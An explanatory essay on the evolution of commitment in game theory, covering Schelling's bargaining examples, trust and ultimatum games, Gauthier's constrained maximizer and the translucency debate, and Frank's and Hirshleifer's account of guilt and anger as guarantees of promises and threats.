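# The evolution of commitment: how selection can favour guilt, anger and promise-keeping, and whether AI training meets the conditions

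## The problem of commitment, from Schelling in 1960

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment binds an agent to an act that will not be in its interest when the time comes. An outside arrangement, such as a contract or a deposit, can bind the agent. So can an inner disposition, which is a standing tendency to act a certain way in a certain situation even when another act would benefit the agent more. Both are called commitment devices. Economists took up the subject in the 1950s as a problem about bargaining and war. Later writers asked whether natural selection could produce agents who bind themselves, and researchers now ask the same about AI training.

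The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) made the founding argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that an agent can sometimes improve its outcome by giving up an option. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the first great treatise on game theory.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he won't go above $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe him, since both know he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he really would walk away, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale does best to accept it. The buyer gets the house for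 $4,000 less than his limit because he made it worse for himself to pay any price above $16,000.

The seller must be able to see the bet. Otherwise, in Schelling's words, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". The bet must also be hard to undo, because the seller could otherwise offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Both sides may lose if they bind themselves irreversibly to incompatible positions, as the committee behind Schelling's Nobel prize pointed out in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005).

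Schelling's example of a promise involves a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both want the release to happen on condition that the prisoner keeps quiet afterwards, but both know that once he is free he will have no reason to. Schelling suggests that if the prisoner has done something he could be blackmailed for, he can confess it to the kidnapper. He then has a reason to keep quiet, because the kidnapper could expose him if he talked.

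Threats can have the same problem. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages would lose by striking, so the employer can refuse and expect the union to back down. The union's leaders could pretend to want revenge enough to accept the loss, but Schelling thought this option "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful". His remark suggests that commitment can come from inner dispositions as well as outside arrangements, and in the late 1980s economists built on it by proposing that emotions bind people to their commitments. However, a threat that works requires no sacrifice because nobody has to carry it out, whereas the maker of a promise that works still has to keep it every time.

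### Backward induction and two small games

Much of the game theory of the 1950s assumed that players could make binding agreements, as Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. The prisoner's dilemma shows how cooperation can fail without them. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried the game on two colleagues in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Steven Kuhn gives the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

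In Myerson's version, each player can be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly players get 30 each, and two aggressive players get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 50 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by being aggressive, whether the other player is friendly (50 rather than 30) or aggressive (20 rather than 0), so both choose aggression and get 20 each.

Suppose the two play twice, and one of them promises to be friendly in the second round if she is friendly in the first, and aggressive otherwise. His friendliness in the second round would be worth 30 to her, more than the 20 she could gain by aggression in the first. But because the second round is the last, he does best by being aggressive in it, whatever happened in the first. She can foresee this, so the promise changes nothing, and both are aggressive in both rounds. Game theorists call this reasoning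 backward induction, which means working out what is best at the last move and using the answer to work out the move before.

Two even simpler games isolate the promise and the threat. Their numbers come from *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021). In the trust game, a trustor has 3 euros and may send them to a trustee. If sent, the money doubles to 6 euros, and the trustee decides how much to return. By then, the trustee does best by keeping all of it. A trustor who foresees this keeps the 3 euros, and the trustee gets nothing. If the trustee were certain to return 4 euros, the trustor would send the money and end with 4 instead of 3, and the trustee would end with 2 instead of 0.

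Call a trustee who returns the 4 euros a sincere type, that is, an agent who honours trust although betrayal would pay more at that moment. An opportunist betrays whenever that pays, and here keeps all 6. What each player ends up with depends on the trustee's type and on what the trustor believes about it:

| Trustee | Trustor believes the trustee is sincere, and sends | Trustor believes the trustee is an opportunist, and keeps the money |
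|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Trustor 4, trustee 2 | Trustor 3, trustee 0 |
| Opportunist | Trustor 0, trustee 6 | Trustor 3, trustee 0 |

Sincerity never earns the trustee more within either column, so the trustee gains from it only when it leads the trustor to switch from the right-hand column to the left.

The ultimatum game is the counterpart for threats. A proposer suggests how to divide 4 euros, in whole euros, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts 1 euro, since 1 is more than 0, and may even accept nothing at all, so the proposer offers 1 or 0. Now suppose the proposer knows that this responder refuses anything below 2. The proposer has to choose between keeping 2 and keeping nothing, and offers 2. Unlike the trustee's gain, this one comes out of the other player's pocket. Commitment makes both players of the trust game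 better off, while in the ultimatum game it only secures a larger share of a fixed sum, and Akdeniz and van Veelen add that even commitments that hurt the common good can evolve. (Real people do often refuse low offers, for reasons that took experimenters years to separate.)

A pair of strategies forms a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. "Offer 2" and "refuse anything below 2" form one because the proposer cannot gain by offering less and the responder never has to refuse anything. But the equilibrium depends on the responder's refusing an offer of 1, and a responder who wants money would accept it. The German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, all players would choose what gives them the highest payoff at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. By that standard,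 the trustor with 3 euros keeps them, and the responder in the ultimatum game never gets more than 1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Schelling's analysis of credible commitments with inspiring Selten's definition. In Selten's terms, a commitment device changes what an agent would do late in the game, and so changes what others do earlier.

### Selection on strategies

So far the players have reasoned their way to a choice. Evolutionary models instead give each agent a fixed strategy. Agents meet, play and collect payoffs. Strategies with higher payoffs then spread, either because payoff stands for the number of offspring or because people copy those who do well. The agents don't need to understand the game. A population is evolutionarily stable if a small number of newcomers with another strategy cannot invade it.

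Selection can sustain more than one strategy in a population. Myerson describes a game in which two rivals can each claim an asset or give way. Suppose the asset is worth 1 to a claimer whose rival gives way. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. An agent who gives way always gets 0. When claimers are rare, they average more than 0, so their share grows. Once they make up more than half of the population, they meet each other so often that they average less than 0, and their share falls. The population settles at a stable mix with half claimers.

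We can apply the same process to trustees, assuming at first that trustors know the share of sincere types but cannot tell one trustee from another. A trustor gains by sending money only if more than three quarters of trustees are sincere, since at exactly three quarters the average return equals the 3 euros the trustor gave up. If nine in ten trustees are sincere at the start, trustors send their money. Sincere trustees then earn 2 euros and opportunists earn 6, so the opportunists' share grows until it reaches a quarter. Past that point trustors keep their money and every trustee earns 0, so nothing brings the sincere types back. If a few trustors still send money by mistake, the opportunists' share keeps growing.

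The result reverses if every trustor can see each trustee's disposition. Sincere trustees then earn 2 and opportunists earn nothing, so a few sincere newcomers can invade a population of opportunists, but a few opportunists cannot invade a sincere population.

A sincere trustee earns money only because he is known to be sincere, but he gives up 4 euros every time somebody trusts him. This is puzzling because selection acts on payoffs, so it seems that it should remove him. Akdeniz and van Veelen resolve this by separating the act from the commitment to it. The unselfish act lowers fitness, but being committed to it can raise fitness because other self-interested agents then behave differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen call such conduct "rationally irrational".

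That answer depends on others being able to tell who is committed. If the trustor mistakes an opportunist for a sincere player, the opportunist earns 6, more than anyone else in the game (bottom left cell of the table). Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that once committed types are common, a mutant that only seems committed has an advantage wherever others read dispositions imperfectly. They propose to set the question aside and look at how people behave, which in their view shows that evolution found some way to make commitment possible. Even if they are right about people, this doesn't explain how sincere people stay recognisable, or guarantee that commitment is possible for agents with a different history.

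Words alone do not make a commitment credible. del Corral (2015), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, points out that the stronger the temptation to cheat, the more the parties need a commitment and the less reason they have to believe one. Someone who expects the others to cheat in a game has the same reason to expect them to break a promise about how they will play.

### Other routes to cooperation

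Commitment differs from repeated dealings, in which agents cooperate because cheating now would lose them more later. Schelling imagined two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. They can split the sum into small instalments so that neither ever risks more than one. Myerson makes the logic exact by following one round of his prisoner's dilemma with a different game, in which two friendly players get 50 each, two aggressive players get 20 each, and neither player gains by departing alone from either pattern. The players can then follow the friendly pattern only if both were friendly in the first round, and the aggressive one otherwise. A player who cheats in the first round gains 20 there but loses 30 in the second game. Neither player ever has to act against their own interest, so they can cooperate without being bound by a commitment.

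Kinship also works differently from commitment. Helping a relative can spread the helper's genes because the relative is likely to carry copies of them, whatever the relative believes about the helper. Partner choice is closer to commitment, since a trustor who can choose between two trustees will pick the one she knows to be sincere. But as Akdeniz and van Veelen note, commitment is also advantageous when partners are fixed, and in the ultimatum game partner choice works against a commitment to refuse low offers, because proposers who can choose will avoid responders who refuse them.

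### Dispositions and records

Observability is the probability that a partner learns an agent's disposition before deciding how to treat it. Reputation is what others know of the agent's past conduct. The two overlap, since past conduct is evidence about a disposition, and Akdeniz and van Veelen count models of reputation among those that fit the idea of commitment. del Corral treats reputation and the social emotions as separate sources of credibility. Her separation is more useful for studying what selection can favour, because a record of past conduct can fail where a direct reading of the disposition would not.

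A record can support a commitment only if other people can see it and later negotiations will follow. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling observed that a negotiator who pledges his reputation needs both the initial offer and the final outcome to be public. A union that deals with many plants can stake its bargaining reputation on one negotiation, while a management with a single plant and no other union to face has nothing comparable to stake.

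Even with both in place, a record can mislead. Suppose a trustee meets ten trustors in turn, and each sends the 3 euros unless the trustee has cheated before. A sincere trustee earns 2 euros ten times, or 20 in all. An opportunist who cheats the first trustor earns 6 and then nothing. An opportunist who returns 4 euros nine times and keeps everything the tenth time earns 24. His record is identical to the sincere trustee's until that last move, so the tenth trustor relies on it and loses 3 euros. That trustor would have kept the money if they could have read his disposition directly.

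## Gauthier's constrained maximizer, 1986, and the dispute over rational dispositions

The trustee who keeps his word until the last deal is an old problem in philosophy. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described a character, the Foole, who holds that reason permits him to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes wanted a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke one. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier looked for an answer that works without a ruler. He argued that people disposed to keep fair agreements can expect to do better than people who are not, so even someone who cares only about her own ends has reason to acquire that disposition.

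Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for him at the moment, as the opportunist does in the trust game. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and treats everyone else as a straightforward maximizer would. She keeps her word even in her last deal, when her reputation no longer matters.

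The constrained maximizer also cooperates only when a deal comes close to being fair and efficient. Gauthier adds this restriction because anyone who accepts every deal that beats having no deal is easy to exploit (Uzan-Milofsky 2006, *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*). He counts a deal as fair if it minimizes the largest concession any party makes, relative to what that party could have hoped for.

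### Transparent, opaque and translucent agents

The argument uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets u'' if both cooperate and u' if both defect, where u'' is greater than u'.

The first case is a world of transparent agents, who can all see each other's dispositions. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier's treatment of this case as a contest between two arguments. The first holds fixed what the other player will do. If the other player will cooperate, a straightforward maximizer gets 1 and a constrained maximizer only u''. If the other player will defect, both get u', so straightforward maximization seems better. Gauthier rejects this argument because transparent agents respond to the dispositions they see. Constrained maximizers won't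 cooperate with a visible straightforward maximizer, so he gets u' from everyone. A constrained maximizer gets u'' from others like her and u' from the rest, so she never does worse than he does, and she does better once she meets another constrained maximizer.

Opaque agents cannot see each other's dispositions, so a constrained maximizer can base its decision to cooperate only on r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population. If constrained maximizers all cooperate, each averages ru'', while a straightforward maximizer averages r + (1 − r)u', which is higher at every value of r. If they all decide against cooperating, they behave exactly as straightforward maximizers do. Constraint therefore never gives an opaque agent an advantage.

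Real people fall somewhere between. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier tacitly assumed transparency in an early version of his theory and came up with the middle case after the British philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out. Agents in this middle case are translucent, meaning they can identify each other's dispositions with reasonable accuracy but not certainty. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she fails to recognise him but he recognises her and exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect and get u'.

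A constrained maximizer therefore starts from u'. With probability r she meets another constrained maximizer, and with probability p the two of them gain u'' − u' each. With probability 1 − r she meets a straightforward maximizer, and with probability q she loses the u' she would have had. On average she gets

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from u'. He gains only when he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, which is worth an extra 1 − u' to him. On average he gets

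u' + rq(1 − u').

Constraint pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Taking u' from both sides and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u')).

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting someone to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what constrained maximizers lose to exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If the payoffs are evenly spaced, with u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − r)/r, so the right-hand side is (r + 1)/r.

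| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | Ratio that p/q must exceed | Limit on q when p is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | about 2.1 | 0.43 |

When nine in ten people are constrained maximizers, they can be exploited in up to two of every five meetings with a cheat and still do better than they would by cheating, because they meet so few cheats. The limit falls to about one meeting in twelve when only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer. However common they are, p must exceed q, since the first term is always above 1.

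The condition also describes how selection would act on the two dispositions. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a ratio of 4. With the evenly spaced payoffs, constraint then pays only if constrained maximizers make up more than a third of the population. Their share grows until they take over if it starts above a third, and shrinks until they are gone if it starts below. As r approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit, so a few constrained newcomers who meet others at random can invade a population of straightforward maximizers only if there is no chance of exploitation, as among perfectly transparent agents. Translucency can therefore explain how constraint lasts once it is common, but not how it became common.

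Gauthier expected translucency to improve because he thought it rational for people to develop their skill at reading dispositions. In Uzan-Milofsky's summary, this improvement raises p and leaves q unchanged. But straightforward maximizers have just as much reason to get better at disguising themselves, and any success raises q.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation. He concluded that it can be made to work for a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but that it needs very demanding assumptions when two rational actors both choose their dispositions. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show what rational people would choose. It is a much smaller problem for evolutionary theory, where everyone is a rule-follower and differences in payoffs between rules take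 the place of choosing a disposition.

### Can others read a disposition?

The British game theorist Ken Binmore rejects the argument's first step, the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, says that game theorists call this idea the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He finds it in Gauthier and in the economist Robert Frank, whose 1988 version relies on emotions and the expressions that reveal them, and he adds that Charles Darwin had already considered and rejected the idea. He gives only brief evidence here, writing that one only has to open a newspaper to read "innumerable accounts of successful deceit".

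Successful deceit shows that q is above zero, which Gauthier had granted when he gave up transparency, but it doesn't show that q is too high. In the middle row of the table, exploiters could succeed in more than a quarter of their meetings with constrained maximizers and still earn less than the constrained maximizers do. The outcome depends on the ratio of p to q, and stories of fraud are not evidence of how often honest people recognise each other.

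Uzan-Milofsky's complaint is harder to answer. She calls translucency a very strong assumption, and points out that Gauthier explains in detail how the skill of reading people supports his conclusion but says little about whether people have that skill or how they would acquire it. His argument then assumes what makes constraint advantageous. Someone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion, and the algebra doesn't provide one, because it takes p and q as given.

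Binmore also has a rival explanation of why people cooperate, which is that they follow norms suited to the repeated dealings of everyday life and bring these norms into the laboratory out of habit. He reports that somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma, but that as they play more rounds against new opponents, they learn that the habit doesn't benefit them there. Two independent surveys of experiments on contributing to a common fund found that about 90 percent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

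These results fit Binmore's explanation, but they don't count against Gauthier's. Players in such experiments are typically anonymous and connected only by computers, so they are opaque to each other, and Gauthier also predicts that constrained maximizers do worse when agents are opaque.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, used translucency to explain the same laboratory behaviour. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator gives up c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A player who intends to cooperate, and believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, expects βb − c. If she switches to defection she saves c, but she believes that with probability α the other player will notice and defect too, so she expects (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is therefore rational for her if and only if αβb is greater than c. If b is 3, c is 1 and β is 0.8, she should cooperate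 when she believes the chance that the other player would notice a switch is above about 42 percent.

Capraro and Halpern, like Binmore, think that subjects carry everyday habits into the laboratory. In their account the habit is a belief about being readable, and in Binmore's it is a norm from repeated dealings. Their condition also differs from Gauthier's, because his p and q describe how well people actually read each other, while α is only what a player believes about her own readability, and she may be wrong. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Such a belief can make people cooperate even when cooperation doesn't benefit them. Selection works on payoffs, so it would favour a player with a more accurate idea of her own readability, unless others really could read her well enough for cooperation to benefit her.

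Even accurately reading other people's dispositions helps only those who can act on what they learn. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. One of them comes to suspect a single rival. He would like to keep the agreement with the honest athletes and break it with the cheat, but they all run in the same race, so taking the drug would break it with everyone. The same problem arises with taxes, and with roads and lighthouses that anyone passing can use. In Gauthier's algebra, a constrained maximizer can defect against one person and cooperate with the next. Where she cannot do that, someone has to keep the cheats out by other means, which may use up the gains from cooperation.

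### Is it rational to act on a disposition worth having?

Even when others can read dispositions well enough for constraint to be advantageous, a constrained maximizer who finds that her partner has already cooperated could still gain by defecting. Many philosophers accept that she was right to acquire her disposition but deny that she is right to act on it now.

The standard case, which goes back to Parfit, involves a hitchhiker stranded in the desert without money. A selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers to take him to town for $100 on arrival. Once they arrive, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. But if he is someone who would refuse to pay, the driver can see this and leaves him in the desert. This is the trust game again, with the driver as trustor and the hitchhiker's life at stake. Being disposed to pay is clearly good for the hitchhiker. The dispute is over whether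 it is rational for him to hand over the $100 once he is safely in town.

Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, adapts another of Parfit's stories to argue that a disposition can be well worth acquiring even though the act it leads to is disastrous and foolish. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats at any cost to himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes, and Joe does so. Joe then takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats at any cost. Tom sees this and leaves him alone, so the pill was a good choice. One day, through a mental glitch, Tom threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat, and both of them die.

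Chappell also imagines a demon who tortures anyone whose reasoning ability exceeds some minimum. People would then do well to reason badly, but that would hardly make it rational to do so. One reply in the discussion of the essay is that the demon rewards a way of thinking for its own sake, while the driver in the desert cares only about what the hitchhiker will do. This answers the demon case but not Joe's, since Tom too cares only about what Joe will do. Another commenter argued that Joe just needs Tom to believe that Joe would ignore a threat, and that Joe must actually be that way only because the story makes Tom a perfect mind reader. If Tom were less perceptive, Joe could try to get the benefit of the pill without taking it.

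Gauthier answers that an act is rational if it follows from a rational disposition. He holds that a fully rational person can reflect on her standard for making decisions and change it. If she does best by becoming a constrained maximizer, the acts that follow from that disposition are rational, even those that leave her worse off, such as the hitchhiker's payment.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objects that by the same reasoning the constrained maximizer should later change back. Once her partner has cooperated, the disposition is of no further use to her, and the best one to have from then on is the straightforward one. Gauthier can avoid this conclusion only if the disposition is permanent. But permanence explains why others trust her without showing that she is rational to go on cooperating. MacIntosh says that such an agent has in effect set herself up, for good reasons, to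 behave irrationally later.

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier never settled what kind of thing the constrained maximizer's disposition is. It could be a mechanism, such as a compulsion or a strong habit, that makes her cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Her behaviour is then constrained, but it is hard to call it free or rational. Or it could be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. With the payoffs used above, exploiting a cooperator yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2/3, so if she values cooperating in its own right at more than 1/3, she does what she most wants by cooperating. Her act is then rational, but she is no longer constraining herself. MacIntosh prefers the second reading.

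Uzan-Milofsky reports that from 1993 Gauthier no longer defended *Morals by agreement*, though he still believed that morality could come from rational agreement. He decided that the theory should start from an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, rather than from the prisoner's dilemma.

Most of this dispute makes no difference to selection. If drivers can read faces, hitchhikers who would pay survive the desert, whether they pay out of compulsion, a liking for honesty or a theory about rational dispositions. But MacIntosh's question about permanence does matter. A hitchhiker who sincerely intends to pay while the driver is looking at him, and loses the intention when he reaches town, would survive just as often and keep his $100. So a constraining disposition can spread only if it is hard to switch off, or if the driver can also see how easily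 it switches off.

### Choosing whom to spare

Gauthier compares only two kinds of player. The philosopher Peter Danielson added others in *Artificial Morality*, where he programmed players and entered them in a tournament of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The players could communicate, and could test and copy each other's principles. The moral players did better than the amoral ones, but the constrained maximizer was not the best of the moral players.

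The constrained maximizer's weakness is that she cooperates even with people who would cooperate with anyone. She expects these unconditional cooperators to cooperate and does the same, so she gets 2/3 with the payoffs used above. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with players whose own cooperation depends on how others behave. It defects against unconditional cooperators and gets 1. Since it does as well as the constrained maximizer against everyone else, it gains on the constrained maximizer for as long as there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

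Those unconditional cooperators can also endanger a population that tolerates them. Among transparent constrained maximizers they earn the same 2/3 as everyone else, so selection doesn't limit their numbers. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from each of them and 1/3 from each constrained maximizer. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than half of the population, straightforward maximizers average more than 2/3 and can spread. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting the unconditional cooperators themselves. Danielson calls one of his chapters "A Moral Monster?", and it is fair to ask whether a player that exploits the innocent still has anything to do with morality. Gauthier had hoped that rational self-interest would lead to ordinary fairness, but Danielson's results suggest that selection for constraint may only produce agents who cooperate with those able to retaliate.

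The argument also requires players to know more about each other. A constrained maximizer only has to predict whether her partner will cooperate with her, but a reciprocal cooperator has to know what its partner would do with somebody else. This is simple for programs that can read each other's code and much harder for people.

### How people leak their decisions

In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher on decision theory, argued that people are normally readable. He started with Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has prepared two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more than taking the second box alone. Yet people who reason this way find the second box empty, just as a refuser finds no driver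 willing to take him.

Soares argued that the prediction only has to be somewhat accurate, in reply to critics who often dismiss the puzzle because nobody can predict people perfectly. People form first impressions at a glance, notice expressions that others can't control, and get to know each other before they share a flat or sign a contract. In these ways they learn something about how a person decides, and they act on it before that person makes the decision. He conceded that con men often seem trustworthy and that shy, honest people often don't.

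One of his examples is a job interview. A candidate who looks confident gets a job worth $100,000, however he then behaves. One who looks shy gets nothing if he is timid, and loses $10 worth of dignity if he is bold, because the interviewers laugh at him. Once he is in the room, being timid never leaves him worse off than being bold, so he plans to be timid. But a person who knows he will be timid looks shy, so he doesn't get the job. Had he been set on being bold, he would have looked confident and been hired.

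A reader objected that Soares had conflated two kinds of leak. In a well-known thought experiment, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but quitting doesn't lower their risk. Trustworthiness might work similarly. A person's values affect what he says, which tells others whether to trust him, and the same values separately affect what he does. Someone who places no value on honesty will reveal this in conversation, whatever he decides about the deal in front of him. If he decides to be honest this once, he loses what he could have gained by cheating, and nobody trusts him any more than before. Soares accepted the point and amended his claim to require that the person would have leaked different information if he had been going to act differently.

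Another reader pointed out that somebody in town might give the hitchhiker a new argument against paying. He could then act on it without having looked any different in the desert.

The amended condition is stricter than selection requires. A person deciding what to do gains nothing from a common cause of his manner and conduct, because his decision doesn't affect that cause. Selection can act on the cause, however, if the same inherited values make people both sound honest and act honestly. Those people receive more trust and leave more descendants, even though none of them could have earned that trust by a single decision. This advantage lasts only until a mutant appears with the honest manner but not the honest conduct.

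## Guilt and anger as guarantees, 1987 to 1989

In 1987 the American economists Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank each proposed that emotions can bind people to their promises and threats. An emotion changes what a person wants at the decisive moment. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason to keep a promise, and someone who is angry enough has a reason to carry out a threat even at a loss. Frank added that involuntary signs such as blushing let others see these emotions before deciding how to act.

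Frank started from Schelling's work and at first thought his own idea was new. In the preface to *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the book that followed his article, he says he later found that Schelling had sketched the idea in 1978, George Akerlof had set it out more fully in 1983, and Hirshleifer had gone further in 1984, in a paper that circulated before it was published. Frank thought none of them had dealt with how people find out which emotions someone else has, which is the subject of most of his book.

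### What an emotion does to the payoffs

Frank compares an emotion to a tax on acting against it. In the trust game described earlier, a trustee who keeps all 6 euros is 4 euros better off than one who returns 4. If he would pay more than 4 euros to avoid feeling guilty, he does best by returning the 4 euros. He is then doing what he most wants, and MacIntosh preferred to understand Gauthier's constrained maximizer in the same way.

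Guilt may not prevent betrayal if the gain is large enough. A trustee who would give up 5 euros to avoid guilt is sincere when betrayal would earn him 4 euros, and an opportunist when it would earn him 50. Frank accepts this. He expects most people to know more acquaintances who would return a lost $100 than a lost $1,000, and he thinks someone who would return $1,000 without hesitation might still keep $50,000.

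In his example of anger, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. To get it back, Jones would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to deter later thefts. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. But if Jones would be angry enough to accept a net loss of $100 to see Smith jailed, and Smith knows it, Smith leaves the briefcase alone and Jones never has to go to court.

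Anger is damaging when it fails to deter. Frank also describes the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who fought for more than 35 years, each attack a response to the one before. Either family could have ended the killing by not answering the latest attack. Both were plainly willing to retaliate, but this did not deter either family from attacking.

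### Emotions that respond and attitudes that don't

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, Hirshleifer distinguished emotions that depend on what the other party has done, such as anger and gratitude, from attitudes that stay the same whatever the other party does, such as benevolence and malice.

The ultimatum game shows why the distinction between malice and anger matters. Suppose a malicious responder is always willing to give up 1 euro to make someone else lose 3, but not to give up 2 to make them lose 2. He refuses an offer of 1 euro out of 4 and accepts an even split, as an angry responder might. But he would also pay 1 euro to make a stranger who had done nothing to him lose 3. Such attacks cost him money and deter nobody, because good behaviour doesn't prevent them. An angry responder bears the cost only when someone has treated him badly.

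Fixed benevolence is a demanding way to guarantee a promise. A benevolent trustee returns the 4 euros only if he values a euro for the trustor at least as much as a euro for himself, and he would then have reason to give money to people who had never trusted him. Guilt about betrayal can make him return the money without making him generous to everyone.

Benevolence can still sometimes make other people behave well. The economist Gary Becker had shown in 1974 how a generous parent can give a selfish child a reason to protect the family's income. Suppose a mother will divide the family's money equally with her son, and he can take $5 for himself in a way that costs her $10. If he takes it, the family's total falls by $5 and his half falls by $2.50, so he does better to leave the money alone. This works only if she divides the money after he has acted. Hirshleifer had stressed the importance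 of this condition, which he called having the last word, in a 1977 paper.

### How others find out

Words alone can't show that someone has a conscience, so Frank's argument in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) relies on signs that are hard to control. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his book, Frank adds posture, breathing, sweating, vocal pitch and facial muscle tension.

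The other party has to see these signs before acting. Frank recalls a political rally in Berkeley where a dog wandered through the crowd, picked out a drugged young man with a blank stare, and urinated on his back. The man didn't react. Getting angry afterwards wouldn't have helped, because his shirt was already wet. Frank thinks the man's problem was that he hadn't looked like someone who would get angry.

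For promises, Frank uses a thought experiment. You have lost an envelope with your name on it and $1,000 inside. Do you know anyone outside your family who would certainly return it? You would never find out if they kept it, so their record can't be what convinces you. Even if they returned your money once before, they may have kept it on another occasion. People who answer yes are relying on a belief about how that person would feel. Frank admits that their confidence doesn't make them right, so the experiment shows that people think they can read dispositions, not that they can. (Psychologists and economists have tested this since 1993.)

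Frank also has an answer for the hitchhiker who means to pay when he gets into the car but changes his mind in town. He argues that a traveller should tip in a distant city, even though leaving no tip would save money and the waiter couldn't retaliate, because honest feelings need practice. Skipping the tip weakens the feelings that would make the traveller act honestly elsewhere, and other people may notice that change even if they know nothing about the tip. If Frank is right, it is difficult to keep looking honest while cheating in secret. But he doesn't measure how noticeable the effect of one small betrayal is, and when he applies the argument to his own taxes, he says he isn't sure that paying them earns him more than evading them would.

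### Why three quarters?

Frank's article also contains a model of how selection would act on such dispositions. Two years later, the *American Economic Review*, which had published the article, printed a comment by Joseph Harrington (1989) and a reply by Frank (1989) under the same title.

The book has a simpler version with round numbers. Some people always cooperate with their partner and others always defect, corresponding to the sincere types and opportunists of the trust game. Two sincere partners earn 4 each, and two opportunists earn 2 each. When an opportunist exploits a sincere partner, the opportunist earns 6 and the sincere partner earns 0. Everyone is free to choose a partner.

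As with Gauthier's transparent and opaque agents, sincere people do better than opportunists if everyone can see types without reducing their payoff, and worse if nobody can see them. When people pair without knowing each other's type and h is the share of sincere people, a sincere person averages 4h and an opportunist averages 6h + 2(1 − h), which is always 2 more.

Now suppose that anyone can find out a partner's type with certainty by giving up 1 from their payoff. A sincere person who uses this scrutiny finds another sincere person and earns 4 − 1 = 3. If she skips it, she earns 4h on average. Scrutiny therefore leaves her better off when 4h is less than 3, which means when h is below 0.75.

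| Share of sincere types (h) | Sincere type who skips scrutiny | Sincere type who pays for scrutiny | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 5.6 |

When the share of sincere types is below 0.75, they all check potential partners, which lowers their payoff to 3. Opportunists can then pair only with each other and earn 2, so the share of sincere types rises. Above 0.75, sincere types stop checking. Opportunists can then exploit them and earn 2 more than the sincere types do, so the share of sincere types falls. The share therefore moves back towards 0.75 from either side.

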